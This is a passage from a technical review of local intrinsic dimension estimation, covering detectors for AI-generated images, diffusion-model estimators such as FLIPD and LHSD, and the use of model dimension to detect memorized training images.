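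The tests covered 24 pairings of a generated image collection with a comparison collection. The images ranged from 32 to 768 pixels a side and included faces, cats, churches, bedrooms and artistic pictures. Accuracy was 100% on all 24 pairings. About 800 generated training images were enough, while many competing detectors rely on far larger training sets. On bedroom images, with small training sets for every method, five other detectors had average accuracies between 63% and 98%.

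multiLID could also identify which generator had made a bedroom picture, with 100% accuracy across seven generators and real photographs. But when the authors trained it on one generator and tested it on another, they found that it transferred very poorly. They acknowledge that this may limit its use on images from unfamiliar generators.

*WildFake* (2024) provides a separate test. It introduces a collection of 3.7 million real and generated images, and compares multiLID with five other detectors on this collection and several older ones. The experiments followed the published recipe, with an untrained ResNet18, 1,600 training images per class and a random forest, but the accuracies were much lower:

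| Training collection | multiLID, same collection | multiLID, four other collections | Other detectors, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 75.8% | 49.9–59.1% | 99.5–99.8% |
| DiffusionDB | 77.2% | 47.0–51.0% | 99.9% |
| ArtiFact | 71.0% | 49.9–55.7% | 92.4–98.2% |
| WildFake | 74.3% | 51.2–62.1% | 89.3–99.7% |

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper had reported 100% accuracy for multiLID on images from ArtiFact and DiffusionDB. They used only 12 of ArtiFact's 25 generators, so their test images may have been less varied than WildFake's. The other detectors in the WildFake comparison may also have benefited from far more training data. Neither difference fully explains the gap, since multiLID fell well short of its published accuracy with the same number of training images.

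If the detector kept the rule for handling neighbours in Ma and colleagues' code, that rule could have inflated the original scores. A generated image, unlike a real one, would always lose a genuine neighbour, because the minibatch contains no original of it. Under the power law with ten neighbours, the first log ratio would then average 2.8/m for real images and 1.9/m for generated ones, even if both came from the same distribution. This difference would probably not be enough for perfect accuracy, but a fresh minibatch that excludes the test images would rule out the effect.

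### Content or processing traces?

If generated images had a higher or lower local dimension than photographs, all their log ratios would tend to shift in the same direction, which a logistic regression should detect. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper tried one on the same features, but its accuracy was only 67% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet, compared with 100% for the random forest. The random forest therefore used a more complicated pattern than a difference in dimension.

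Several of their results suggest that multiLID detects traces of how the images were made or stored. Three of the seven sets of bedroom pictures came from the same trained model, run with different procedures for removing noise. Their subjects should be very similar, yet multiLID separated the three sets perfectly. In another test, the "real" images also came from image generators. They were chosen because their artistic style resembled that of the images to be detected. The accuracy was still 100%, so the detector had learned to separate two machine-made collections rather than real images from generated ones.

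Blurring and JPEG compression keep the subject of a picture but disturb its fine detail. They cut the detector's accuracy from 100% to between 51% and 71% when it was trained only on clean images. Training it on blurred and compressed images brought accuracy back to 100%. An operator can therefore prepare the detector for known kinds of processing, but images shared online may have gone through other kinds.

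The WildFake experiments tried more changes on a multiLID detector with 74.3% accuracy on unaltered images:

| Change to the test images | multiLID accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shrinking to 128 pixels | 59.3% |
| Shrinking to 64 pixels | 51.3% |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 55.7% |
| JPEG compression, quality 35 | 53.3% |
| Cropping | 59.5% |
| Mirror flip | 58.9% |

The result for mirror flips is especially informative because flipping a picture changes which pixels line up with those of the reference images, and so the distances between them, without changing the picture's subject or amount of fine detail. The strongest of the other detectors, which compares images with text labels, fell only from 99.7% to 96.1%.

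A direct test would pair real and generated images of the same subjects and give both the same size, file format and compression. The image pairs that Gushchin and colleagues made from descriptions of photographs already control for subject. If multiLID could still separate such pairs after identical processing, including those from generators absent from its training data, its signal would not come only from how the dataset was assembled.

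Many other detectors also do poorly on images from newer generators. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) trained detectors on images from two generators, and some had accuracies below 55% on images from unfamiliar generators. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), most existing detectors had accuracies between 46% and 75% on images collected from real-world use. The paper suggests that later processing weakens the low-level traces these detectors rely on. Its own detector reached 95% to 98% on the same images.

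*Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found a similar gap between familiar and new generators. Its method, which trains only on real images, did worse than two other detectors on the collection they had trained on. On a newer set, its AUC was 95.3%, while theirs were 81.3% and 87.6%.

Recent studies of generated images still use dimension. *GLID* (2026) uses a form of LID to address weaknesses in face-forgery detectors. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) uses dimension to help explain why the middle layers of large image models separate real from generated images better than the output does. It finds that estimated dimension rises and then falls through the layers, and takes the peak as a sign of more varied features. This finding could help in choosing a layer, but it gives little information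 about whether any one image is real.

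## Local dimension read from generative models

A generative model can replace the reference images in an LID estimate. Neighbour-based estimators rely on a few distances from the input to other data, and in high dimensions even the nearest data are far away. A model trained to imitate a data set has to learn how many ways the data can vary around each point. It learns this from the whole training set, so regularities across a million photographs can inform its estimate for one. After training, a user can query the model at a single input without searching for neighbours.

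The two kinds of generative model that matter here are normalizing flows and diffusion models. A normalizing flow turns random noise into data through a chain of invertible steps. Each step stretches or squeezes volume by a known factor, so the flow can calculate the probability density at any input. A diffusion model trains on data with many amounts of added noise. For each amount, it learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data and points in the direction where that density rises fastest. To produce an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score.

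### What blurring does to density

Suppose data evenly cover a flat d-dimensional sheet in D dimensions, with density c on the sheet. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The density of the noised data at a point on the sheet sums the contributions of data at every distance s along it:

p_σ = c · (2πσ²)^(−D/2) · ∫ exp(−s²/2σ²) = c · (2πσ²)^((d−D)/2),

because the integral over the sheet is (2πσ²)^(d/2). The density is therefore proportional to σ^(d−D). Noise along the sheet changes nothing, since as much data arrives at each spot as leaves it, but noise in the other D − d directions thins the data out. In a plane, doubling σ leaves the density unchanged in the middle of a large filled square, halves it on a long line and quarters it at an isolated point. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

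d = D + ∂ln p_σ / ∂ln σ.

Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, proved that ln p_σ follows this straight line on any smooth manifold, up to a bounded error. A bounded error can still oscillate, so their result does not guarantee that the derivative matches the line's slope. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved the result for the derivative on curved manifolds and on collections of manifolds with gaps between them. Their proof requires the point to lie on one of the manifolds and the density there to be continuous and positive.

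Leung and colleagues also connect the formula to the neighbour-based definition. If the noise is uniform over a ball of radius r, the density of the noised data at x is F(r) divided by the ball's volume, and the formula returns r·F'(r)/F(r), the growth rate at distance r. With Gaussian noise, it returns a weighted average of growth rates, and on a flat sheet most of the weight is at distances around σ√d. The noise level σ therefore sets the distance scale of the estimate, as the neighbourhood size k did before.

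It also brings back some of the same errors. Every point on the bell curve has an LID of 1, but with σ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.80 at the centre and 2.24 three standard deviations out. With σ = 0.1, it gives 0.99 and 1.08. Tempczyk and colleagues found that this error grows with the square of the distance from the centre.

### From several flows to one diffusion model

LIDL, the method of Tempczyk and colleagues, applies the formula directly. It adds several levels of noise to the training data, trains a separate flow on each noised version, and evaluates the log-density of the input under every flow. A line fitted to these log-densities against ln σ has a slope of about d − D.

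The estimate depends only on the slope, so an error that shifts every log-density equally does not affect it. But the slope is a large negative number when D is much larger than d. For a 14-dimensional manifold in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the slope is −770, so a 1% error changes the estimate by nearly eight dimensions. Flows also have trouble learning low-dimensional manifolds.

Kamkari and colleagues get the slope from a single diffusion model. Gaussian noise spreads probability in the same way that heat spreads through a solid, so the heat equation gives the rate of change: ∂p_σ/∂ln σ = σ²·∇²p_σ, where ∇² adds up the second derivatives along all the coordinates. Dividing by p_σ and writing s for the score turns this into

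d ≈ D + σ²·(div s + ‖s‖²).

The divergence, div s, adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. Their estimator, FLIPD, puts the learned score into this formula at one small σ. (The formula is for models that only add noise. Most diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, which requires a rescaled version.)

In the flat sheet example, the score is zero on the sheet. A small distance away, in any of the D − d directions perpendicular to the sheet, the score points back toward it with magnitude (distance)/σ². The divergence is therefore −(D − d)/σ², and the formula returns D − (D − d) = d.

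Computing the divergence exactly takes D derivative calculations, one per coordinate. To estimate it with less computation, one can multiply the matrix of derivatives by a few random vectors, called probes, and average the results.

### A point at height h

Most adversarial images lie off the data manifold, so the formula's behaviour there matters for detection. At height h above the flat sheet, the score points straight back with length h/σ², while the divergence stays at −(D − d)/σ². The formula then gives

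d + h²/σ².

The estimate rises without limit as σ shrinks, even though the data still vary in the same number of directions. Neighbour-based estimates show the same effect, since the growth rate above a sheet was m·(1 + h²/s²). Setting the disc's radius s to σ√m makes the two expressions equal.

The optimization-based attack in Ma and colleagues' tests changed CIFAR-10 images by an average length of 0.37. If that whole change points off the manifold, the excess is:

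| Noise level σ | Excess over the true dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 55 |
| 0.005 | 5,476 |

The last value cannot be a local dimension, because it exceeds the image's 3,072 coordinates. The formula could therefore flag a faint attack that an estimate from minibatch neighbours would miss, but it would also flag random noise of the same length, which has nearly the same excess.

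Kamkari and colleagues hope that FLIPD will prove useful for detecting adversarial examples, and point out that it is differentiable. That is a drawback for a defender, because an attacker can use the gradient. The neighbour-based detector at least obstructed naive attackers, because its neighbours changed abruptly as the input changed.

### Counting directions

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use the direction of the score instead of its rate of change. They prove that, as the noise shrinks, the score near a manifold points straight at the closest point on it. Their method, often called the normal-bundle estimator, works as follows:

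1. Make 4D noisy copies of the input, using a small σ.
2. Compute the score at each copy and stack the results into a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the scores extend along each of D perpendicular directions.
4. Sort these values and look for the largest drop. The number of values above the drop estimates D − d.

The method relies on the score depending much more strongly on the manifold's shape than on how densely the data cover it when the noise level σ is small. Earlier work discussed in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) found that the shape contributes terms of order 1/σ² to the score, while the density contributes terms of order one. At σ = 0.01, the shape terms are about 10,000 times larger. A model can therefore learn where the data lie even if errors in its score are too large for it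 to learn their density.

For 10- and 50-dimensional spheres embedded in a 100-dimensional space, the score-based method estimated dimensions of 11 and 51, while the maximum-likelihood estimator with five neighbours estimated 9.6 and 35.5. For synthetic images of blurred blobs with 100 free parameters, the score-based method estimated 98 and the maximum-likelihood estimator 40.

For MNIST, the highest estimates for each digit ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Stanczuk and colleagues recommend taking the maximum over many points, which is sensible for a whole manifold but discards the differences between individual inputs. On complicated data, there may also be no sharp drop in the singular values. *Losing dimensions* (2024) uses the singular values of the score's matrix of derivatives instead of the stacked scores, and reports that this is more robust in high dimensions.

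### Filtering out the normal directions

Small errors in the network can make FLIPD inaccurate, because it obtains d by subtracting one large number from another and the divergence sums errors over every direction. With D = 3,072 and d = 10, a network that makes the pull toward the manifold 1% too weak everywhere shifts the estimate by 31 dimensions.

Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, removes this accumulated error. The method, LHSD, starts with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, with its sign reversed. Each of its eigenvalues measures how quickly the score changes along one direction. For small σ they fall into two groups: d of them near zero, for directions along the manifold, and D − d near 1/σ², for directions off it. LHSD passes every eigenvalue λ through the filter

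f(λ) = 1 / (1 + (|λ|σ²/c)^p), with c = 0.1 and p = 4,

and adds up the results. An eigenvalue near zero counts as almost 1. One at 1/σ² counts as about 0.0001, and if the network gets it wrong by 1%, it still counts as about 0.0001. In the example above, the error that moved FLIPD by 31 dimensions moves the filtered count by about 0.01.

Finding all the eigenvalues would be slow, so LHSD uses a standard approximation, the Lanczos method, to estimate the filtered sum from a few multiplications of the Hessian by random vectors. With eight probes and five steps each, it needs 40 such multiplications, compared with 3,072 for the exact divergence. Random probes also suit LHSD better because their error depends on the number of directions that survive the filter, about d, rather than the much larger number it removes.

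The filter also changes the result for off-manifold points. At height h above a flat d-dimensional sheet, the Hessian does not depend on h, so with an exact score LHSD returns d, while FLIPD returns d + h²/σ². LHSD is therefore the better measure of dimension, but it removes the h²/σ² term that a detector could use to identify off-manifold points.

### Accuracy on synthetic manifolds

Kamkari et al. and Osada both tested on mixtures of manifolds with known dimensions. The table gives the average absolute error, measured in dimensions. ESS is a neighbour-based method that uses angles instead of distances.

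| Test | Dimensions in the mixture | D | FLIPD | Normal bundle | LIDL | ESS | LHSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamkari and colleagues | 10, 30, 90, flat | 100 | 1.3 | 61.6 | 8.5 | 21.9 | – |
| Kamkari and colleagues | 10, 80, 200, flat | 800 | 14.3 | 715 | 121 | 1.4 | – |
| Osada | 10, 30, 90, flat | 100 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 63.7 | 28.6 | 1.6 |
| Osada | 10, 80, 200, flat | 1,024 | 86.0 | 529 | 478 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
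| Osada | 10, 80, 200, flat | 3,072 | 256 | 2,949 | 2,007 | 76.0 | 4.7 |
| Osada | 10, 80, 200, curved | 3,072 | 1,241 | 2,986 | 454 | 74.7 | 5.2 |

In the last three rows, answering 80 for every point would give an average error of 63, better than every method except LHSD.

Part of FLIPD's collapse comes from the network. Kamkari and colleagues used fully connected networks for their synthetic data. For all data with 100 or more coordinates, Osada used UNets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, and reshaped each list of numbers into a grid. Convolutions exploit relations between adjacent pixels, which randomly rotated synthetic data lack. LHSD worked with the same networks, so the filter helps, but the test does not show how well FLIPD would do at D = 3,072 with a better-suited network.

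The other methods' errors also depended on their settings. The normal-bundle method's error fell from 715 to 19 when Kamkari and colleagues changed the cut-off between large and small singular values. ESS had an error of 1.4 in their test, which used 1,000 neighbours, and about 75 in Osada's, which used 200. Two hundred neighbours can span at most 199 directions around their average, although Osada reports that adding more did not help.

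FLIPD was more accurate than LHSD in some tests. On a flat 900-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, LHSD's error was 11.5 and FLIPD's was 7.8. Osada also embedded three shapes, with dimensions from 1 to 3, in a space of 784-pixel clothing pictures. LHSD's errors were between 0.6 and 0.7 on all three, while FLIPD's were 0.3 on one and 1.6 on the other two.

A detector may only need to rank inputs by dimension. FLIPD ranked the points perfectly in all of Kamkari and colleagues' mixtures, even where its estimates were far from the true dimensions. The standard maximum-likelihood estimator scored at least 0.999 out of 1 for ranking on every mixture, despite an average error of 72 on the 800-dimensional one, although Kamkari and colleagues conclude that neighbour-based methods like it cannot match FLIPD's ranking. Dimensions as far apart as 10, 80 and 200 are easy to rank, so these mixtures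 provide little evidence about which method would better separate two photographs of dimension 100 and 110.

### What an estimate costs

Training the model takes more computation than any other step, but anyone with a suitable pre-trained diffusion model can skip it. The original version of LIDL requires training a new flow for every noise level. Kamkari and colleagues showed that LIDL can instead take its log-densities from a single diffusion model, and Osada tested that version.

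FLIPD took 0.13 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 random probes, compared with 10.8 seconds for the normal-bundle method. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, FLIPD took 0.2 seconds per image with a single probe, while the normal-bundle method would have needed two and a half hours per image just to collect the scores.

Those speeds depend on accepting some random error. On the embedded shapes, Osada timed the exact version of FLIPD at about 120 seconds and LHSD with two Lanczos steps at 0.5 seconds. Using only eight probes reduced FLIPD's time to 1.3 seconds but raised its average error above 12.9, even though the shapes had at most three dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues had found that 50 probes were enough to keep images in roughly the right order, but that requires less accuracy than estimating the dimension itself.

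### Choosing the noise level

All the proofs let σ shrink to zero, which is impossible in practice. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) notes that the score grows without bound as the noise vanishes. The network therefore has to fit an increasingly irregular function. Very fine scales are also uninteresting. Stored pixel values are rounded, so at the smallest scale a collection of photographs is a set of isolated points with dimension zero. At a slightly larger scale, the variation is mostly camera noise.

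Tempczyk and colleagues suggest a σ at least ten times the standard deviation of any noise the user wants to ignore. This may not be enough for images. At ten times the noise, each noisy direction adds about 0.02 to the slope formula's estimate at a typical data point, which comes to 59 dimensions over 3,000 directions. At a hundred times the noise, the total falls to 0.6, but such a large σ can blur away real variation as well. When they used too much noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a cluster of dark garments was estimated to be zero-dimensional.

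A point may have more than one reasonable local dimension. Kamkari and colleagues trained a model on points spread over the surface of a thin ring. FLIPD gave a dimension of 2 at low noise and 1 at higher noise, where the ring is indistinguishable from a circle. They propose computing the estimate at 50 noise levels and choosing the one at the "knee", where the curve levels off. With fully connected networks, this worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and gave average dimensions of about 130 and 170, respectively.

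The method failed with UNets. The curves had no knee, or had one at a negative dimension, although the UNets generated much better pictures. With an exact score, the formula is an average of growth rates, which are never negative, so the negative values must come from errors in the learned scores. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that UNets remove noise well from fine detail but less well from broad patterns. Evaluating the score at the clean image may also contribute, because a network at noise level σ is trained mostly on inputs about σ√(D − d) away from the manifold and may be unreliable on it.

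LHSD users can check the noise level σ by plotting the eigenvalues and looking for a value of σ at which almost none lie near the filter's cut-off. Osada calls the share of eigenvalues near the cut-off the transition mass. This share is also low when the cut-off has moved past both groups of eigenvalues, so the user has to look at the plot too. A clean gap between the groups shows that the network treats two sets of directions differently, but Osada acknowledges that there is no established way to verify that those sets match the real data. LHSD always returns a number between 0 and D, so its estimates, unlike FLIPD's, give no obvious sign when the network is wrong.

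The noise level may partly explain why estimates for MNIST disagree. Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions from neighbours, whereas the diffusion models gave 130 or more. Neighbour-based estimates are too low in high dimensions, as the blob pictures showed. They also measure variation at the distance between one handwritten digit and the next, while a small σ picks up tiny variations in stroke and shading. Stanczuk and colleagues support their figure of 152 with autoencoders, networks that compress a picture to a fixed number of values and then restore it. Restoration kept improving until the number of values was near 152. This supports the existence of many small variations, though an autoencoder describes the whole set and doesn't measure the dimension at one digit.

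### Dimension or busy detail?

Nobody knows the true local dimension of a photograph, so researchers often compare estimates with the size of the picture's PNG file, which grows with the amount of detail that cannot be predicted from nearby pixels. Kamkari and colleagues found these rank correlations:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
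| Normal bundle | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| ESS | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

FLIPD estimates rise with image complexity. They are lowest for simple shapes and flat backgrounds and highest for textured, crowded scenes, and the LHSD rankings look similar. Tempczyk and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on images with higher LIDL estimates.

The correlation with PNG size is weaker evidence that FLIPD values measure dimension. The values came from UNets, whose curves had no sensible knee but whose estimates correlated with PNG size better than those of fully connected networks. If a score network were too sensitive to fine texture, its estimates would correlate well with PNG size and still be wrong about dimension. At higher noise levels the correlation falls, although the ranking of images still looks reasonable by eye. On 1,600 pictures from the web, FLIPD with Stable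 Diffusion at a moderate noise level seemed to depend more on the contents of a scene than on its colouring.

A detector with a fixed threshold on FLIPD would therefore flag busy pictures first, as one based on neighbours does.

### The model's dimension and the data's

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse when using these methods: data LID, the local dimension of the true distribution, and model LID, the local dimension of the distribution the model has learned. For both, each independent constraint on what counts as a valid image removes one direction in which the image can vary, so a point subject to ℓ such constraints has local dimension D − ℓ. If a model has learned a spurious constraint, such as a fixed layout for a certain kind of picture, its LID at those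 pictures is lower than the data LID.

A formula that uses a learned score can at best give model LID. This is useful for studying the model, and Ross and colleagues base an account of memorization on the difference between model LID and the LID of the data distribution. It complicates judging an input, because a low value can mean that the picture is simple, that the model has lost some of the variation in the data, or that σ is too large. The choice of training data matters here as the choice of reference images did earlier, but changing the training data means training a new model.

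Model LID also requires the input to lie on the model's manifold. Ross and colleagues restrict their framework to models that fit well, because model LID and data LID have no meaningful relation where the two manifolds do not align. An image from an unfamiliar source may lie well off the model's manifold, where h²/σ² can dominate the slope formula. Methods for out-of-distribution inputs therefore combine the LID estimate with the model's likelihood.

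Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, with 16,384 numbers in place of 786,432, so the local dimension is estimated for the compressed version rather than the original. Kamkari and colleagues argue that compression preserves local dimension because the encoder is continuous and the decoder nearly reverses it, and Osada relies on the same argument. They did not test this claim. The estimate would not reflect any fine variation that the encoder discards, including a faint adversarial pattern.

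## Memorized training examples and low local dimension

Model LID describes what a generative model has learned, so it can reveal a fault in the model as well as in an input. If a model has memorized a training photograph and reproduces it nearly exactly, its outputs near that photograph hardly vary, even though real photographs of that kind can vary in many directions. The model LID there should therefore be unusually low. A low value is the warning sign here, whereas in the 2018 claim about adversarial images it was a high value.

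In the extreme case, the model gives one exact image a positive probability (a point mass). The local dimension there is zero, as it is for exact duplicates in a data set.

### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Ross and colleagues generalize this idea. Under their manifold memorization hypothesis, a model memorizes at a point when its learned manifold contains the point but has too small a dimension there, though not necessarily zero. In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion generates variations on a picture from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. The variations are far from the original in pixel space, so a search for near-identical copies would miss them, but they vary in only a few ways.

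Comparing model LID with data LID distinguishes two kinds of memorization. In overfitting-driven memorization, model LID is lower than data LID because the model has lost variation present in the true distribution. In data-driven memorization, the two match and both are low. The model has learned the distribution correctly, but its outputs may still reveal a private or copyrighted image. A prompt can cause data-driven memorization by adding constraints, which can lower the local dimension but never raise it. For instance, few different images fit the prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa".

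More training data or a better model can fix overfitting, but data-driven memorization needs a change in the data. Comparing a model's likelihoods on training and test images, a common check for overfitting, doesn't detect data-driven memorization.

Overfitting-driven memorization implies copying in a precise sense. Under an earlier definition by Robi Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an output copies a training example if both lie in a small ball to which the model gives at least λ times its true probability. Around the example, the model's probability for a ball of radius r grows as r^(model LID) and the true probability as r^(data LID), so

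model probability / true probability is proportional to r^(−(data LID − model LID)).

With a model LID of 10 and a data LID of 12, shrinking the radius tenfold multiplies the ratio by 100. The ratio therefore exceeds any λ in a small enough ball, and a model that generates enough images will almost certainly produce a copy. Data-driven memorization may not meet this definition, because a perfect model has a ratio of 1 everywhere.

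### Duplicates, logos and templates

Ross and colleagues prove that independent draws from a distribution can repeat exactly only at a point where data LID is zero. If one image appears 1,000 times in a representative training set of a million, a correct model should produce it about once in every thousand outputs. They therefore classify memorization caused by duplication as data-driven.

Kim and Lee (2026) disagree in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*. They restrict the data-driven category to inherently simple images and exclude duplication because it comes from biased sampling. For example, if a web crawler collects the same poster from a thousand shops, the poster is overrepresented in the training data, but the distribution the model was supposed to learn is not concentrated on it.

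The dispute is about whether the true distribution is the one that produced the training set or the one its makers wanted. Ross and colleagues themselves describe data-driven memorization as a mismatch between the two. Removing the duplicates is sensible on either view, but the choice of view affects what a detector should flag, because Kim and Lee do not consider data-driven cases undesirable.

It is harder to tell whether a model has memorized a plain logo, such as a white disc on a red background. Such pictures vary in few ways, so data LID is low and a good model's LID is low too. The model may have learned the design from thousands of different pictures without copying any of them, so low model LID alone is not enough to show that it has reproduced one particular file.

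In a template, most of the picture stays fixed and one detail changes, such as the colour of a carpet in an advertisement. If a single number describes the colour, model LID is 1. If the training set contains the advertisement in many colours, data LID is also 1 and the memorization is data-driven. If the training set contains only one version, and comparable photographs of rooms vary in hundreds of ways, the model has overfitted. Telling these cases apart requires estimating data LID as well as model LID.

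### Experiments on small models and Stable Diffusion

Ross and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on 100 points from a mixture of a circle and a single point at its centre. By chance, one training point on the circle was isolated from the others. The model produced near-exact copies of both this point and the centre, and its estimated LID was about 0 at both. The true LID is 1 on the circle and 0 at the centre, so the example contains both kinds of memorization.

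They then generated 50,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 models, a diffusion model and StyleGAN2-ADA, which turns random numbers into an image in one pass. For each image, they found the most similar training image by two measures. The first was pixel distance, adjusted for how crowded the training data are. The second was the distance between features from SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. They labelled the 250 or 300 closest matches by each measure by hand as exact copies, partial copies or not memorized.

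Estimated model LID was generally lower for the memorized images. Data LID, estimated from each training image's neighbours, was much lower for the exactly copied images, which suggests data-driven memorization. The partial copies had similar data LID to other images but lower model LID, as expected from overfitting. The authors chose the diffusion model's noise level by checking how well the estimates tracked memorization in 1,000 generated images, so the test was not fully independent of its labels. They also adapted the data LID estimator to make point masses easier to detect.

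The Stable Diffusion experiment compared 86 training images that Ryan Webster had found the model to reproduce with 2,000 other LAION images, 2,000 everyday photographs from COCO and 251 drawings of game creatures. The memorized images had relatively low LID estimates, even when the estimates were computed without captions. A simpler measure, the difference between the model's scores with and without the caption, seemed to separate the memorized images better, but it requires the caption. The experiment could not distinguish the two kinds of memorization because no method for estimating the data's LID could handle images of this size.

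### Why complexity has to match

Simple pictures have low LID estimates whether or not a model has memorized them, and models are more likely to memorize simple pictures. A detector could therefore do well by measuring simplicity alone. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the StyleGAN2-ADA images with the lowest estimates were the simplest, not necessarily the memorized ones. Dividing each estimate by the picture's PNG size slightly improved the separation between memorized and other images. Simplicity does not explain the Stable Diffusion result, because the game drawings were simpler than the memorized images but had higher estimates.

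Osada controlled for image complexity when testing LHSD, the estimator that filters out off-manifold directions. He generated 200,000 images with a standard CIFAR-10 diffusion model, selected those most similar to training images by the same two measures, and identified 126 memorized ones by eye. He compared these with non-memorized images whose PNG size was within 249 bytes of the memorized images' average. LHSD separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.87%.

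This is the strongest evidence that low estimates reflect more than simplicity. The test included no other detectors, so it does not show that LHSD is better than them. It is also weak evidence of how many false alarms to expect in practice. Only about one in 1,600 of the generated images was in the memorized set, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 2,000 other images along with at most 126 memorized ones. Those 2,000 could include images even simpler than the ones in the matched test.

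### Losing dimensions gradually

A model can go through an intermediate stage between normal variation and exact copying. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues trained diffusion models on subsets of five image collections and estimated the dimension each model had learned. The estimate was stable for training sets of about 10,000 images or more, fell smoothly as the number dropped from about 10,000 to 1,000, and was close to zero for smaller sets. They call the intermediate stage geometric memorization. On several collections, the images generated at this stage looked foggy and less saturated, although the effect was not clear for faces.

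They measured the dimension around a single fixed position, the origin of pixel space, so the curve shows how the model changes, not which training images it copies. The curve also depends on the noise level, which they kept very small. At a fine enough scale, any finite training set consists of isolated points, and the question is whether the network fills the gaps between them.

Their theory predicts that the directions in which the data vary most will collapse first, so the model loses prominent features before fine details. This happens because a fixed number of examples leaves wider gaps along a longer range. If 100 points are spread evenly over a length of 10, the gaps are about 0.1. Over a length of 1, they are about 0.01. Noise with σ = 0.02 merges the points on the shorter length into a continuous line but leaves those on the longer one as separate peaks.

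In the theory, memorization at a point x begins when the noise variance falls below

t_c(x) = √( D/(2 ln N) · (a/2 + ω²(x)) ),

where N is the number of training examples, a measures the overall spread of the data, and ω²(x) is larger if x lies along directions of wide variation. Going from 1,000 examples to a million doubles ln N and lowers the threshold by only about 29%. This formula assumes that ln N is large compared with D. For images it is tiny, and a more complicated equation takes its place.

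### Which examples does a model memorize?

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) attributes differences in memorization between examples to how much other data surrounds them. A diffusion model with unlimited capacity, trained perfectly on a finite set, learns a blurred copy of each training image. The model can produce images between examples whose blurs overlap, but near an isolated example it can only reproduce that example.

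The theory measures coverage by F(r), the share of data within distance r, at a fixed radius set by the noise. With n training examples, a ball of that radius holds n·F(r) of them on average. If n is 10,000 and F(r) is one in a thousand, the model has about ten neighbours to interpolate between. If F(r) is one in a million, it usually has none. The theory predicts that, as the number of dimensions grows, the model switches sharply from generalizing to memorizing when the expected number of neighbours approaches zero.

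LID does not depend on the overall level of F, so coverage provides information that data LID does not. In the circle experiment, the isolated point had the same data LID as every other point on the circle, but the model copied it because it had no close neighbours. Coverage helps predict where a model will overfit, and low model LID can then show that the model has overfitted there.

To test this, Merger and Goldt trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models copied training images in sparse regions more often, and the same model produced both copies and new images. The transition between copying and generating new images was gradual, not sharp as in the theory. The models copied cars and trucks more often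 than aeroplanes and ships, whose backgrounds are more uniform, and portraits with hats more often than portraits without.

A model trained on a mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs memorized the digits less. This appears to contradict the finding that models memorize simple images more often. Part of the explanation may be that copies were counted by comparing an output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. If a training image has an exact duplicate, those two distances are equal, so even a perfect copy never counts. The same problem affects near-duplicates. A model may therefore be less likely to overfit simple images, which have more neighbours, but more prone to data-driven memorization of them, because some are duplicates or near-duplicates.

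### Finding the memorized part of an image

LID measures the number of directions in which an image can vary, but not which parts of the image vary. Kim and Lee compare two images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with an LID of 64. In one, changes in, for example, pose and lighting affect the whole picture. In the other, only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels varies, and the remaining 4,032 pixels are fixed copies of a training image.

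They locate fixed pixels from the curvature of the log-density along each pixel's axis. For a model that only adds noise, if the curvature at pixel i is h_i, the variance of the clean pixel given the noisy image is

σ²·(1 − σ²·h_i).

A curvature of 1/σ² leaves a pixel with no variance, so the model has fixed its value. But a prompt for a black background also fixes many pixels, even when the model isn't copying a training image. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of a less closely fitted model, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version of it.

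They tested the result against masks of the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that either covers. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the results were:

| Method | Overlap, templates only | Overlap, all images | Detection AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every pixel | 0.56 | 0.52 | – | – |
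| Curvature alone | 0.59 | 0.52 | 86.1% | 8.2% |
| Earlier method based on attention to words | 0.75 | 0.56 | 88.6% | 39.0% |
| Curvature minus that of the model without the prompt | 0.90 | 0.95 | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Curvature minus that of an earlier version | 0.92 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 90.0% |

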